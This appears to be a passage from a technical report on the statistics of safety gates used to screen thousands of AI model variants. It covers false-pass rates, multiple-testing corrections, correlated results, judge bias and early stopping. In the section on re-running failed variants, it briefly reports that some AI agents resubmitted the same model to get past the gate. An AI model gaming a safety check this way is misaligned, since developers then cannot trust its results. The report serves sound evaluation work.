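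A non-inferiority result still gives false reassurance if the test can't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one. The European Medicines Agency calls this ability assay sensitivity. It warns that poor sensitivity makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which raises the chance of a false finding of non-inferiority. A set of prompts so mild that neither model ever fails would have the same effect, and collecting more responses wouldn't help. In drug trials, the best check is a third group of patients who receive a placebo, where that is ethical. A developer can make a similar check by testing a model already known to be degraded. If that model passes, the prompts or the judge need fixing.

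### Guard bands and the tolerance band

Metrology, the science of measurement, separates the limit on an item's true value, which OIML calls the tolerance limit, from the limit on its measured value, which OIML calls the acceptance limit. The gap between them is the guard band. In the running example, the tolerance limit is a failure rate of 2% and the acceptance limit is the pass threshold, 1.5% in the original gate, so the guard band is half a percentage point.

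In this report, the tolerance band is the margin by which a variant may *measure* worse than the incumbent and still pass. With a threshold of 1.5% and an incumbent at 1%, it is half a point. When the incumbent's rate is known, the tolerance band and the guard band add up to the full margin, here one point. A noisier test needs a wider guard band, which leaves a narrower tolerance band. A developer who instead widens the tolerance band because the scores are noisy will pass more degraded variants.

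The simplest decision rule, which OIML calls simple acceptance, has no guard band and accepts any item whose measured value is within the tolerance limit. OIML notes that the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50% for an item measured very close to the limit. In the example, simple acceptance would mean a threshold of 20 failures, and about 56% of degraded variants would pass. Because of this risk, users of the rule usually also limit the measurement uncertainty. In one rule for verifying measuring instruments, twice the standard uncertainty may be at most a third of the permitted error. With a margin of one point, that would require about 7,000 responses per variant, and a variant exactly at the limit would still pass about half the time.

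Guarded acceptance sets the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit. The gap between the two, called the guard band, is often twice the standard uncertainty, which keeps the probability of accepting a bad item to 2.3% or less if the errors follow a bell curve. For a variant with a true failure rate of 2%, the standard uncertainty with 1,000 responses is 0.44 points. The guard band is then 0.89 points and the threshold is 11 failures, which gives an exact false-pass rate of 2.0%.

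*Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, includes worked examples of a related rule, under which an item passes only if the probability of false acceptance is below a chosen maximum. The exact binomial test sets a threshold in this way, which lets the developer choose the error rate directly.

If the developer estimated the noise from only a few repeated runs, the guard band should be wider still. OIML gives the example of a laboratory that screens farm animals for a banned steroid. The laboratory estimated its standard deviation from ten prepared samples, then multiplied it by 1.83 to get a guard band with 95% confidence. If it had known the standard deviation precisely, the factor would have been 1.645. For a standard deviation estimated from 20 runs of a safety test, the factor is about 1.73.

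Correlated responses have a larger effect. With ten responses to each of 100 prompts and a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, the number of failures for a degraded variant had a standard deviation of about 10.4. A guard band based on that figure would be about 18 failures wide, which would lower the threshold from 20 to roughly 2 and cause most acceptable variants to fail.

### Balancing the two errors

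With the number of responses fixed, the developer can reduce false passes only by rejecting more good variants. The table shows the trade-off for 1,000 independent responses.

| Threshold | Tolerance band (points) | Guard band (points) | Degraded variants that pass | Acceptable variants that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 0 | 56% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15% | 5% |
| 13 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6% | 13% |
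| 12 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4% | 21% |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2% | 30% |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1% | 42% |

Lowering the threshold from 15 failures to 10 cuts the false-pass rate from about 15% to 1%. Among 5,000 variants, the expected number of degraded ones that pass falls from 38 to two or three, while the number of acceptable ones rejected rises from about 230 to about 1,980. Lowering the threshold from 15 to 12 rejects about 26 more acceptable variants for each additional degraded one it keeps out, and lowering it from 12 to 10 rejects about 145 more.

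The acceptable false-fail rate depends on how much a variant costs to train and how much the good ones differ. In an automated search on small models, a rejected variant may have taken only half an hour of GPU time, and many others may be almost identical, so the developer can accept a false-fail rate of 20% or 40%. For a large model with only 50 candidates, rejecting 40% of the good ones could lose the project's best result, and a longer test would be a better use of money.

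Manufacturers make the same calculation. OIML describes a supplier whose machine makes precision resistors, of which 10% are out of tolerance. Inspection with a small guard band accepts 84 of every 100, and about one of those is out of tolerance. Of the 16 rejected, seven are within tolerance. The supplier considers this cheaper than buying a better machine.

In this example, the guide's "consumer's risk" is the share of all items produced that are both bad and accepted. Unlike α, it depends on how many bad items the process makes. For the original gate, with a threshold of 15 and 5% of variants degraded, 15% of degraded variants pass, but the consumer's risk would be only about 0.8%, which sounds reassuring. A factory can estimate its share of bad items by measuring a sample very accurately. A developer starting a new search usually doesn't know how many variants will be degraded, so α is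 a better basis for the threshold.

Passing a variant with a true failure rate of 2.1% is much less serious than passing one at 5%, and the gate in the example almost never does the latter. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026), an economics paper, weights each wrong decision by the distance between the item's true value and the threshold. Mistakes close to the threshold then add little to the total loss, which never falls as the noise grows. This weighting suits harms that grow in proportion to the failure rate, but not failures so severe that a single case is a disaster.

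Lu and Smits also show that more noise can raise the average quality of the items that pass, even as the loss from wrong decisions grows. In their main example, where values follow a bell curve and errors are independent, this can happen only if a noise-free test would accept more than about 80% of items. Many searches could be in that range, so a rise in the average safety of accepted variants doesn't show that the gate has improved.

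### How many responses the test needs

To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs more responses. Let p₀ be the failure rate of an acceptable variant and p₁ the unacceptable rate. To keep false passes at α, the threshold must lie z_α standard errors below p₁, where z_α is the bell-curve value exceeded with probability α (1.645 for 5%). To keep false fails at β, it must lie z_β standard errors above p₀. The two distances have to fit into the gap between p₀ and p₁. Solving for the number of responses gives

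n = [ z_α √(p₁(1 − p₁)) + z_β √(p₀(1 − p₀)) ]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

To distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 2% with both error rates at 5%, the numerator is (1.645 × 0.140 + 1.645 × 0.0995)², or about 0.155, and the denominator is 0.0001, which gives about 1,550 responses. The formula relies on a normal approximation, so the developer should check the result with the exact binomial test. The exact calculation gives about 1,570 responses and a threshold of 22 failures, which keeps both error rates just under 5%.

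| Unacceptable rate | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 5% | 490 |
| 2% | 5% | 5% | 1,550 |
| 2% | 2.5% | 5% | 1,920 |
| 2% | 1% | 5% | 2,400 |
| 1.5% | 5% | 5% | 5,290 |

The number of responses needed depends far more on the margin than on the error rates. Cutting the false-pass rate from 5% to 1% increases the number by about half, while cutting the margin from one point to half a point more than triples it. The 2.5% row matches the usual standard for drug trials, a two-sided 95% confidence interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side.

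All these numbers are effective sample sizes. With two responses per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, the test needs about 2,330 responses to match 1,550 independent ones. An imperfect judge also increases the number needed. With a judge that catches 90% of unsafe responses and flags 1% of safe ones, the test needs about 3,090 responses, even if the developer knows those error rates exactly.

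### Comparing answers to the same prompts

If the incumbent's rate isn't known precisely, the developer has to allow for noise in both scores. If the two models answer separate sets of prompts, each needs about 2,640 responses for a margin of one point and a 5% rate for each type of error. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce that number considerably. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends such paired comparisons for AI evaluations because they cancel the noise that the two scores share.

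Each prompt then has one of four outcomes: both models fail, neither fails, only the variant fails, or only the incumbent fails. The first two add nothing to the difference between the scores. All the information about that difference comes from the discordant prompts, those on which just one model fails. If *V* is the number on which only the variant fails and *I* the number on which only the incumbent fails, the difference in measured rates is (V − I)/n. The variant is non-inferior with a margin Δ if

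(V − I)/n + 1.645 × √[ V + I − (V − I)²/n ] / n < Δ.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, the variant alone fails on six and the incumbent alone fails on four. The difference is 0.2 percentage points and its upper confidence limit is about 0.7, which is below the one-point margin, so the variant passes. If the counts are 12 and six, the difference is 0.6 points and the upper limit is 1.3, so the variant does not pass. The normal approximation is rough with so few discordant prompts, but simulations can show whether the actual false-pass rate is close to 5%.

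Many statistics packages include McNemar's test for such paired data. It checks whether *V* exceeds *I* by more than chance would explain. With *V* = 12 and *I* = 6, the one-sided p-value is about 12%, so the variant isn't significantly worse. A developer who uses McNemar's test as a gate would pass it, and would be back to the rule that makes smaller tests easier to pass.

The benefit of pairing depends on how often the models fail on the same prompts. If half of the incumbent's failures recur in the variant, the test needs about 1,570 prompts, compared with 2,640 responses per model without pairing. That overlap is realistic if the within-prompt correlation is 0.5, because about half of the incumbent's failures would recur if it answered the same prompts again. Pairing helps little if the failures are mostly random.

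Pairing doesn't cancel judge errors that affect only one of the models. Arawjo warns against running any significance test on uncorrected judge scores and shows a case where a judge in "substantial agreement" with human raters produces an entirely false result.

### Tests that allow no failures

For the most serious failures, a developer may want to reject a variant after a single unsafe answer. A variant with failure rate *p* gives *n* safe answers in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence. For small rates, the answer is approximately 3/n (the "rule of three"), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A thousand safe answers therefore show that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 safe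 answers.

If the test produces one failure, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. Some common methods don't work when there are no failures, because they give a confidence interval of zero width. The textbook interval adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error, which is zero when the measured rate is zero. The bootstrap resamples the observed data, and every resample of 1,000 safe answers also has no failures. An exact binomial limit avoids this problem.

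To rule out a failure rate of 2%, a zero-failure test needs only 149 responses, about a tenth of the 1,550 calculated above. But an acceptable variant with a true rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of producing no failures, so the gate would reject 78% of such variants. A variant would pass 95% of the time only if its true failure rate were nearly 60 times lower than the 2% that the test rules out. Zero-failure tests therefore suit behaviour that a good model almost never shows. For behaviour that the incumbent shows in 1% of responses, a larger test with a threshold above zero rejects far fewer good variants.

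## How false passes add up across thousands of variants

A false-pass rate is the probability that one degraded variant passes one test. A search tests thousands of variants, and each degraded one could pass by chance. The developer therefore has to decide how many false passes the whole search may produce (its error budget) and derive the rate for each variant from that total.

### The expected number and the chance of at least one

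Suppose a search includes *M* degraded variants, each with the same false-pass rate α. The expected number of false passes is the sum of their individual chances of passing, or *M*α. In the running example, *M* is 250 and the original gate's α is about 15%, which gives the 38 false passes calculated earlier.

To find the chance of at least one false pass, start with the chance of none. Each degraded variant fails the gate with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, all *M* of them fail with probability (1 − α)^M. The chance that at least one passes, called the family-wise false-pass probability, is therefore

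1 − (1 − α)^M ≈ 1 − e^(−Mα).

With α at 15% and 250 degraded variants, at least one false pass is practically certain. Lowering the threshold to 10 failures cuts α to about 1%, which would be strict for a single test, but the search would still produce about 2.6 false passes on average, with a 92% chance of at least one.

At a false-pass rate of 15%, the probability that at least one degraded variant passes exceeds one half once the search has tested five degraded variants. If 5% of variants are degraded, that takes about 100 variants in all. At a false-pass rate of 1%, it takes 69 degraded variants, or about 1,400 variants in all.

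| Degraded variants tested | α = 15% | α = 1% | α = 0.1% | α = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 39% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 250 | over 99.9% | 92% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% | 5% |

These figures assume that every degraded variant fails on exactly 2% of responses. If half of the 250 had a true failure rate of 3%, the expected number of false passes under the original gate would fall from 38 to about 19. *M*α is therefore an upper limit on the expected number of false passes when α is the false-pass rate at the unacceptable level.

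### How many variants are degraded

*M* counts only the degraded variants, because an acceptable variant that passes is not an error. Biologists use the same formula when they test thousands of genes or molecules, but their textbook examples usually put the total number of tests in the exponent. *Beyond the one-way ANOVA for ’omics data*, for instance, calculates a 40% chance of at least one error in ten tests at the 5% level, and *Harnessing the complexity of gene expression data from cancer* shows that an error is nearly certain by 300 tests at the 1% level. Both calculations assume that every null hypothesis is true, which for a safety gate would mean that every variant was degraded. In the example, using all 5,000 variants instead of the 250 degraded ones would predict about 770 false passes, 20 times the correct number.

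Unfortunately, the developer doesn't know *M*. A real search might produce almost no degraded variants or a majority.

The developer can roughly estimate *M* from the overall pass rate. In the example, acceptable variants pass 95.2% of the time and degraded ones 15.4%, so if 91.2% of variants pass, about 5% must be degraded. This calculation works only because the example has two failure rates. In a real search, many variants would have failure rates between 1% and 2%, where the gate often rejects variants that aren't degraded, so the developer would overestimate *M*.

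A direct measurement is more reliable. The developer could draw 100 variants at random, before applying the gate, and test each on 10,000 responses. This would take a million responses, a fifth of what the original screen uses. If five of the 100 turned out to be degraded, the 95% confidence interval for the degraded share of the whole search would run from about 1.6% to 11.3%, which puts *M* between roughly 80 and 560. That range is wide, but it excludes the possibility that half the variants are degraded. A developer who can't make this measurement can assume the worst case, in which all 5,000 are degraded.

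### The share of passes that are degraded

About 4,520 acceptable variants also pass the original gate, so the 38 false passes make up only 0.8% of the roughly 4,560 total passes. Even so, at least one false pass is practically certain.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, introduced this measure to statistics as an alternative to the family-wise probability. They define it as the expected proportion of errors among the rejected null hypotheses (here, the variants that pass), and count the proportion as zero if the test rejects none. With *N* variants in total, the share is approximately

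Mα / [ Mα + (N − M)(1 − β) ].

The false-pass share depends heavily on *M*. If half of the 5,000 variants were degraded, the same gate would pass about 385 degraded and 2,380 acceptable variants, for a share of 14%. If 90% were degraded, the share would be 59%. If all of them were degraded, every pass would be a false pass, so the share would equal the family-wise probability.

A developer who doesn't know *M* can still put an upper limit on the share of passes that are false. The expected number of false passes is at most *N*α, its value if every variant were degraded. Benjamini and Hochberg divide this by the observed number of passes, which in the example gives 770 / 4,560, or about 17%. The developer can't claim the lower figure of 0.8% without evidence that degraded variants are rare.

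### Which measure to limit

The right measure depends on what happens to the variants that pass. If the developer uses all of them, perhaps as specialised models for different customers, the expected number of false passes is the most useful figure, because each one does separate harm. In the example, 38 customers would receive a model that fails twice as often as it should. The average failure rate would barely reflect this, rising only from 1% to about 1.008% if every model handled the same number of prompts.

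If the variants that pass go on to a second, more careful test, the false-pass share matters more. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of screening chemicals for drug development, where too many false leads would burden the confirmatory phase. A false-pass share of 0.8% would waste very little of the second test, and even 14% might be tolerable.

Developers often deploy just one of the variants that pass. If they pick it at random, the chance that it is degraded is the false-pass share. But developers rarely pick at random. They might choose the most capable variant, and some degraded variants may be more capable because they refuse less. The chance that the chosen variant is degraded could then be far higher than 0.8%. The family-wise probability is an upper limit on this chance however the developer chooses, because a degraded variant can be chosen only if at least one has passed. Benjamini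 and Hochberg likewise recommend limiting the family-wise probability when several treatments compete with a standard one and a single winner is chosen.

The family-wise probability is also the right measure when even one bad pass would be intolerable. For example, a variant that helps someone make a weapon may cause harm as soon as anyone can use it, and the safety of 4,500 other variants doesn't offset that harm.

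### Corrections for a batch of known size

The simplest way to limit the family-wise probability is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the chosen limit by the number of tests. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their individual chances. If each of *N* variants has a false-pass rate of at most 0.05/*N*, the family-wise probability is at most 5%, even if every variant is degraded. For 5,000 variants, each false-pass rate can be at most one in 100,000.

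*A Guideline to Univariate Statistical Analysis for LC/MS-Based Untargeted Metabolomics-Derived Data* applies the same rule to 3,252 chemical measurements and calculates a family-wise probability of 4.9%. For independent tests, an exact formula, 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/N), permits a slightly higher rate for each test. With 5,000 variants, that rate is less than 3% higher, which hardly justifies assuming independence.

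A developer could divide the error budget unequally, for example by allowing a higher false-pass rate for 50 promising variants than for the rest. This works as long as they fix the division before seeing any scores and the rates across all variants add up to no more than 5%.

*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) describes a method that is less strict than Bonferroni but gives the same protection against false passes. The developer calculates each variant's p-value with the exact binomial test and sorts the variants from lowest to highest. The first variant passes if its p-value is at most 0.05/5,000. The limit for the next is 0.05/4,999, then 0.05/4,998, and so on until a variant misses its limit. That variant and all those after it fail. The limit rises because each pass leaves fewer variants that could still produce the first false pass. Holm's procedure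 keeps the family-wise probability at or below 0.05 however many variants are degraded.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false-pass share instead. It uses the same sorted list but works from the other end:

1. Choose the highest acceptable share, *q*, for example 5%.
2. For the variant in position *i*, calculate the limit *q* × *i*/*N*.
3. Find the last variant on the list whose p-value is within its limit.
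4. Pass that variant and every variant above it.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate the difference with a trial that compared two heart-attack treatments on 15 outcomes. Under Bonferroni, a difference needed a p-value of at most 0.0033 to count as significant, and three did. The lower death rate under one treatment had the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095, so it was not significant under Bonferroni. It was significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, where the limit for the fourth-smallest p-value is 0.05 × 4/15 = 0.013.

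Applied to the running example, with 1,000 independent responses per variant, the rules give:

| Rule | Threshold | Expected false passes | Chance of at least one | False-pass share | Acceptable variants that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gate | 15 | 38 | over 99.9% | 0.8% | 4,520 |
| 5% per variant, no correction | 12 | 9 | over 99.9% | 0.2% | 3,760 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, share of 5% | 12 | 9 | over 99.9% | 0.2% | 3,760 |
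| Benjamini-Hochberg, share of 1% | 8 | 0.5 | 38% | 0.03% | 1,580 |
| Bonferroni or Holm, 5% | 3 | 0.0007 | 0.07% | under 0.01% | 48 |

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5% usually gives the same threshold as an uncorrected test at 5%, though in about a third of searches chance would lower it to 11. It makes almost no correction because most variants pass, so the limit near the end of the list is close to the full 5%. The actual share of false passes among the variants that pass is only about 0.25%. Benjamini and Hochberg prove that this share is at most *q* × *M*/*N*, here 5% of 5%.

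The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sets a stricter threshold when more of the variants are degraded, and it does not need the value of *M* to do so. If 4,500 of the 5,000 variants were degraded, an uncorrected threshold of 12 would pass about 169 degraded and 396 acceptable variants, a false-pass share of 30%. The procedure would usually lower the threshold to 7, which would pass about three degraded and 109 acceptable variants.

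Bonferroni and Holm reject 99% of acceptable variants when the test has only 1,000 responses. The family-wise probability in the example is far below the permitted 5%, partly because only 250 variants are degraded and partly because the threshold must be a whole number. A developer who wants family-wise protection and a useful number of passes needs a test with more responses.

All these corrections assume that the developer chose the batch of variants before testing. They don't cover an open-ended search in which agents keep proposing new variants after seeing the scores, which requires a different way of dividing the allowed error among tests.

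### The price in responses

The formula from the single-variant test also gives the number of responses for a corrected one. Lowering the false-pass rate from 5% to 0.00001 raises z_α from 1.645 to 4.265. With an unacceptable rate of 2%, an acceptable rate of 1% and a false-fail rate of 5%, the test needs

n = (4.265 × 0.140 + 1.645 × 0.0995)² / 0.0001 ≈ 5,800 responses

for each variant, compared with 1,550 for a single test. The normal approximation is a little too cautious this far into the tail, and an exact binomial calculation gives about 5,300.

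A false-pass rate 5,000 times lower therefore requires less than four times as many responses. On a bell curve, the probability of a result more than *z* standard errors from the mean falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so z² grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/α. The number of responses depends on the square of a sum that includes *z*, so it also grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants.

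| Variants | False-pass rate for each | Responses for each | Responses in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,550 | 1,550 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2,750 | 27,500 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3,900 | 390,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 5,020 | 5 million |
| 5,000 | 0.001% | 5,800 | 29 million |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 6,120 | 61 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005% | 8,270 | 8.3 billion |

Each tenfold increase in the number of variants adds about 1,100 to 1,200 responses to the test of each one. *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests on power, effect size* (Lazzeroni and Ray, 2012) reports the same pattern for genetic studies, which may test millions of DNA variations. Going from one test to ten requires 70% more data, while going from one million to ten million requires only 13% more. These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Under that assumption, the paper's rule of thumb is to multiply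 the sample size for a single test by about 1 + 0.68 × log₁₀(number of tests), which is about 3.5 for 5,000 tests.

The factor in the running example is slightly higher, at 3.7, because the gate tests in only one direction and counts vary more for degraded variants than for acceptable ones.

The logarithm applies to the number of responses needed per variant, so the total still grows slightly faster than the number of variants. Correcting for 5,000 variants raises the total from about 7.8 million responses to 29 million. Holm's procedure requires fewer responses when most variants are acceptable. After about 4,500 have passed, the p-value limit is about 0.0001 instead of 0.00001. By the same formula, about 4,700 responses per variant would then be enough to pass 95% of the acceptable ones.

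Tests that allow no failures follow the same rule. If an allowed 5% chance of error is split equally among *N* variants, the upper limit on each variant's failure rate after *n* safe answers rises from about 3/n to about (3 + ln N)/n. For 5,000 variants, this is about 11.5/n, so a thousand safe answers rule out a failure rate above 1.15% instead of 0.3%. Showing that a variant's failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 115,000 safe answers.

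### Correlated variants

The formula for the chance of at least one false pass assumes independent tests, but variants in a search usually answer the same prompts. If the developer happens to draw mild prompts, every variant scores better than it should. The variants may also share a base model and much of their training data, so they tend to fail on the same prompts.

Correlation between variants' results changes how the number of false passes varies from search to search. It doesn't change the expected number, which is the sum of the variants' individual chances of a false pass, because those chances stay the same. In the extreme case, 250 degraded variants would give identical answers, so they would all pass or all fail. With a false-pass rate of 15%, the expected number would still be about 38, but 85% of searches would have no false passes and the other 15% would have 250.

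Real variants fall between that extreme and independence. Let *H* stand for the luck that all the variants share in one search, such as unusually mild prompts, and let α(H) be the false-pass rate for a given value of *H*. Once *H* is fixed, the remaining errors are independent, so the earlier formula applies. Averaging over all values of *H* gives

P(at least one false pass) = 1 − E[ (1 − α(H))^M ],

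where E denotes the average. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, use a formula of this form for the best of several model scores.

Suppose the correlation between the variants' failure counts is 0.5. This would happen if the within-prompt correlation is 0.5, each variant gives one response per prompt, and the degraded variants have the same chance of failing on each prompt. If the scores follow a bell curve, the results for the two thresholds are:

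| Threshold | Expected false passes | Chance of at least one, independent | Chance of at least one, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 38 | over 99.9% | 90% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 92% | about 33% |

With a threshold of 10, two-thirds of searches would have no false passes, and the rest would average seven or eight. With a threshold of 15, about 82 degraded variants would pass if the prompt set were one standard deviation milder than average, and about two would pass if it were one standard deviation harsher.

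When every variant in a search is tested on the same prompts, all the results may depend on one lucky set of prompts. If the developer passes no degraded variants, that is weaker evidence that the gate works than the number of variants suggests. Drawing new prompts for each variant would remove this correlation between results, but the developer would lose the advantage of comparing models on the same prompts.

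A noisy measurement of the incumbent has a similar effect, because its error enters every comparison. Yang and Chen point out that margins are correlated when each subtracts the same comparator's score, even if the models' scores are independent. If the incumbent and the variants have equally noisy independent scores, the correlation between any two margins is 0.5. Testing the incumbent on 50,000 responses, as suggested earlier, removes most of this correlation.

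The Bonferroni correction and Holm's procedure are both valid under any correlation between tests, though *Overview of frequent pattern mining* notes that Bonferroni tends to be too strict when the correlation is strong. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, so a developer who screens every variant on the same prompts should check by simulation that the false-pass share stays within the limit.

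### How many independent tries 27 variants are worth

The best-documented case of selection among many variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by asking users to choose between anonymous answers from two models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models. The paper discloses that some of its researchers worked at Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard. It recommends permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants.

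Yang and Chen asked how much 27 private attempts should raise the standard of evidence. If a company's 27 variants are all exactly as good as a rival's model, the best of them will probably look better by luck. Luck raises the selected variant's score, just as it lowers the failure count in a false pass at a safety gate. The effect is smaller when the variants' scores are more closely correlated, since 27 copies of one model offer only one chance at a lucky score.

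Yang and Chen calculated the critical value for several assumed correlations. The critical value is the number of standard errors by which the published model must lead to keep the error rate at 5%. They also calculated how many independent variants would require the same critical value. The last column of the table shows the results of using their critical values in the formula for the running example, again with a false-fail rate of 5%.

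| Correlation between scores | Equivalent independent tries | Critical value | Responses per variant in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 4.8 | 2.31 | 2,370 |
| 0.71 | 9.2 | 2.54 | 2,700 |
| 0.56 | 14.0 | 2.68 | 2,900 |
| 0.42 | 18.5 | 2.77 | 3,040 |
| No assumption (Bonferroni) | 27 | 2.90 | 3,250 |

The 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries, depending on how correlated their results are. The number of responses needed grows only logarithmically with the number of tries, so going from 27 tries to about five saves only 27% of the responses, and going to 19 saves 6%. To claim either saving, the developer would have to show that the correlation is high enough.

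The correlation between variants is difficult to measure. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on two benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of general knowledge. The typical correlation between two variants was about 0.90 across individual answers, but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores, which determined the ranking. The mathematics benchmark had less than a tenth of the questions, so its score was noisier, and it accounted for 91% of the variance of the average. Allowing for a different selection of subjects in the knowledge benchmark raised the correlation to 0.92.

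The correlation also depends on the training method. In larger families of fine-tuned models, the typical correlation of the average score was between 0.42 and 0.58, but in a family trained on preferences between answers it was 0.81. Yang and Chen also show that the calculation requires the lowest correlation between any two variants. An average correlation can hide one unusual variant that gives selection a nearly independent chance of a false pass.

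These results concern leaderboard scores for accuracy, and nobody has shown that safety failures are correlated to the same degree. Yang and Chen took the number 27 from Chatbot Arena as a reference and didn't measure any Llama 4 variant. Their method also assumes a fixed set of candidates, so it doesn't cover searches where earlier scores are used to design new variants, like those run by Chen and colleagues' agents.

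Their audit of another leaderboard suggests that ordinary noise can be a bigger problem than hidden selection. Of 394 comparisons between neighbouring models from different providers, 391 lacked statistical support even before any correction for private variants.

### Errors that all responses share

The logarithmic scaling applies to noise that shrinks as the developer collects more responses, but a judge's bias doesn't shrink. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, found a consistent bias outside safety testing. Judges made 577 choices that their instructions didn't support and that held when the order of the answers was swapped, and all 577 followed the same forbidden rule.

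With the earlier judge that catches only 60% of unsafe responses, a degraded variant's observed failure rate is 1.2% instead of 2%. If the developer applies the Bonferroni correction for 5,000 variants without noticing the bias, the actual false-pass rate is:

| Responses | Intended false-pass rate | Actual false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at most 0.001% | 0.2% |
| 5,800 | at most 0.001% | 64% |
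| 20,000 | at most 0.001% | nearly 100% |

Testing each variant on more responses lets more degraded variants pass, because the pass threshold moves closer to the unacceptable rate of 2% while a degraded variant's observed rate stays near 1.2%. With 5,800 responses, about 160 of the 250 degraded variants would pass a gate designed to have at most a 5% chance of passing even one.

The judge's bias may also differ between variants, which limits how many the developer can safely screen. If that bias has a standard deviation of τ percentage points in the measured failure rate, the threshold must lie z_α × τ below the unacceptable rate to keep false passes at α, even with unlimited responses. With an acceptable rate of 1% and an unacceptable rate of 2%, τ can be at most 1/1.645, or 0.61 points, for a single variant and 1/4.265, or 0.23 points, for 5,000 variants. Above these limits, the threshold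 falls below 1%, and the gate rejects more than half of the acceptable variants however many responses the developer collects.

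## Stopping a test early without raising the false-pass rate

Screening 5,000 variants takes about 29 million responses if every test runs to its full length of 5,800. Many tests could end sooner. For example, a variant with 30 failures in its first 500 responses is almost certainly degraded, so the other 5,300 responses are unnecessary. But each early look at the results gives a degraded variant another chance to pass by luck, so the test has to account for those looks.

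### Re-running a failed variant

The crudest way to give a variant extra chances is to retest it whenever it fails. A degraded variant passes the original gate about 15% of the time. If it gets three independent tries and needs to pass only one, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. With five tries the chance is 56%, and with ten it is 80%. Allowing three tries per variant would raise the expected number of false passes in the running example from 38 to nearly 100.

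Some of Chen and colleagues' agents did this by resubmitting the same model. If the retries use the same prompts, their results are correlated, so the false-pass rate still rises, but by less.

Retesting doesn't raise the false-pass rate if the developer plans it in advance and pools the results instead of keeping the best one. Three runs give 3,000 responses. If the threshold stays at 1.5%, or 45 failures, a degraded variant passes less than 3% of the time. The plan has to cover every variant, because adding responses only after a variant fails the test gives it a second chance to pass.

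### Checking a test before it is finished

Suppose the developer uses the non-inferiority test at the 5% level. The threshold is 12 failures in 1,000 responses or 29 in 2,000, and either test alone has a false-pass rate of about 4%. The developer might collect 1,000 responses, pass the variant if it has at most 12 failures, and otherwise collect another 1,000 and apply the second threshold to all 2,000. A degraded variant then passes 6.5% of the time, above the 5% limit.

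Checking more often raises the false-pass rate further. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) simulated 50,000 drug trials in which the drug had no effect. Each trial had up to 200 patients per group, and the analyst checked for a significant benefit after every ten patients per group. A single check had a 2.5% chance of a false positive, but the chance of at least one over 20 checks was 14.8%.

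With no limit on the number of checks, a variant that fails on exactly 2% of responses is certain to pass eventually. Statisticians have known this since the 1940s, and Francis Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Repeated checking is still common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

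Stopping a test early to *fail* a variant can't create a false pass. The fixed test with 5,800 responses has a threshold a little above 70 failures, and once a variant exceeds it, no later response can change the result. A degraded variant exceeds it after about 3,700 responses on average, so stopping at that point saves over a third of the responses.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

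In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which allows a decision after every response. The test keeps a running score that compares two possible failure rates for the variant, 1% and 2%. The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at a failure rate of 1% divided by their probability at 2%.

1. Start the score at zero.
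2. For each safe response, add ln(0.99/0.98), or about 0.01015. Safe responses are slightly more likely from an acceptable variant.
3. For each unsafe response, subtract ln(0.02/0.01), or about 0.693. Unsafe responses are twice as likely from a degraded variant.
4. Pass the variant if the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α).
5. Fail the variant if the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)).
6. Otherwise, collect another response.

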